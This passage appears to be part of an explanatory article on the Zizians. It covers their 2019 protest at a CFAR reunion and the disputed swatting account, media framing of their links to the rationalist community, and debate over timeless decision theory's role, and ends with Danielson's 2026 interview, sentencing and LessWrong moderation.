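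In November 2019, LaSota, Borhanian, Leatham and Gwen Danielson, who had started a housing project on boats with LaSota, protested at a CFAR reunion at a campground in Occidental, Sonoma County. Some wore robes and masks. A group of children was there for a separate event. Police responded to a 911 call, wrongly believing that the protesters were armed, and arrested all four. They then sent in a SWAT team because they mistook a maintenance worker for a fifth protester with a hatchet.

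The four sued Sonoma County, alleging that officers had used excessive force, denied them medication and mocked them for being transgender. A court dismissed the suit. They also accused CFAR's staff of "swatting" them, or making a false report to send armed police after them. Danielson defended that account in a LessWrong post, *(Re)introduction of a rationalist dragon, and clarifications on Ziz's character*. In the comments, another user replied that the camp's staff had made the call, and that the protesters had emailed more than a hundred people that day in a message that twice used the words "If you do not want to die". If that is right, people had some reason to be frightened, though it doesn't excuse how police treated the protesters afterwards.

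The protest took place more than five years before SFGate's article appeared, so the community did not invent its break with the group after the killings. The Wall Street Journal's headline said that a Silicon Valley intellectual society had "kicked them out". Other outlets stressed the group's origins. The Nation (2025) wrote that the Zizians "spun off from Yudkowsky's Rationalist group", and said that Yudkowsky had founded both CFAR and MIRI, which makes a loose community sound like one man's following. Both accounts can be true, since a group can grow out of a community and then be thrown out of it. But a reader who learns only about the origins can easily take the killings as evidence against rationalists and effective altruists in general.

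Some insiders think the community bears some responsibility. One argument concerns timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky set out in 2010. Roughly, the theory is that people should choose as if they were deciding for everyone who reasons like them in the same position. It implies that a person who reliably refuses to give in to blackmail gives blackmailers no reason to try. LaSota's circle read this as a demand to resist every serious wrong, whatever the consequences. They were furious that MIRI had, as they saw it, paid a blackmailer. In the LessWrong comments, one user objected that the sum was too small to reward months of harassment, so MIRI had not made itself a target. The same thread includes a complaint that some people drew "extremely confident conclusions" from Yudkowsky's theory and then policed others. Another commenter thought that a belief system that justifies violence is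 especially dangerous among rationalists, "who are known for taking ideas seriously".

These are individual forum users, but they had good reason to defend their community and didn't entirely do so. Their argument is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because many people have read the same essays and only seven face charges. A CFAR employee told the Chronicle that LaSota looked for recruits who were isolated and extremely vulnerable, which may matter more than any decision theory. Snyder dictated a long letter to Yudkowsky from jail that said he had once been a follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying, "Audience should not be a reward for crime."

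Danielson gave an interview to Rolling Stone in April 2026. The magazine presented it as the first time any of the "so-called Zizians" had told their side, which was exaggerated, since Zajko had sent the Associated Press an "Open Letter to the World" a year earlier. But Danielson was unusual in being free to talk at length. She said she had broken off contact in 2022, before the attack on Lind, and no report has linked her to any of the killings. Also in April 2026, a Sonoma County court sentenced her over the 2019 protest, after she pleaded no contest to misdemeanour charges.

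A moderator of the rationalist forum LessWrong left her post up because it contained information about events that had deeply affected the community. But the moderator barred her from posting much else there until at least the end of the trials of LaSota and Zajko, and probably permanently.
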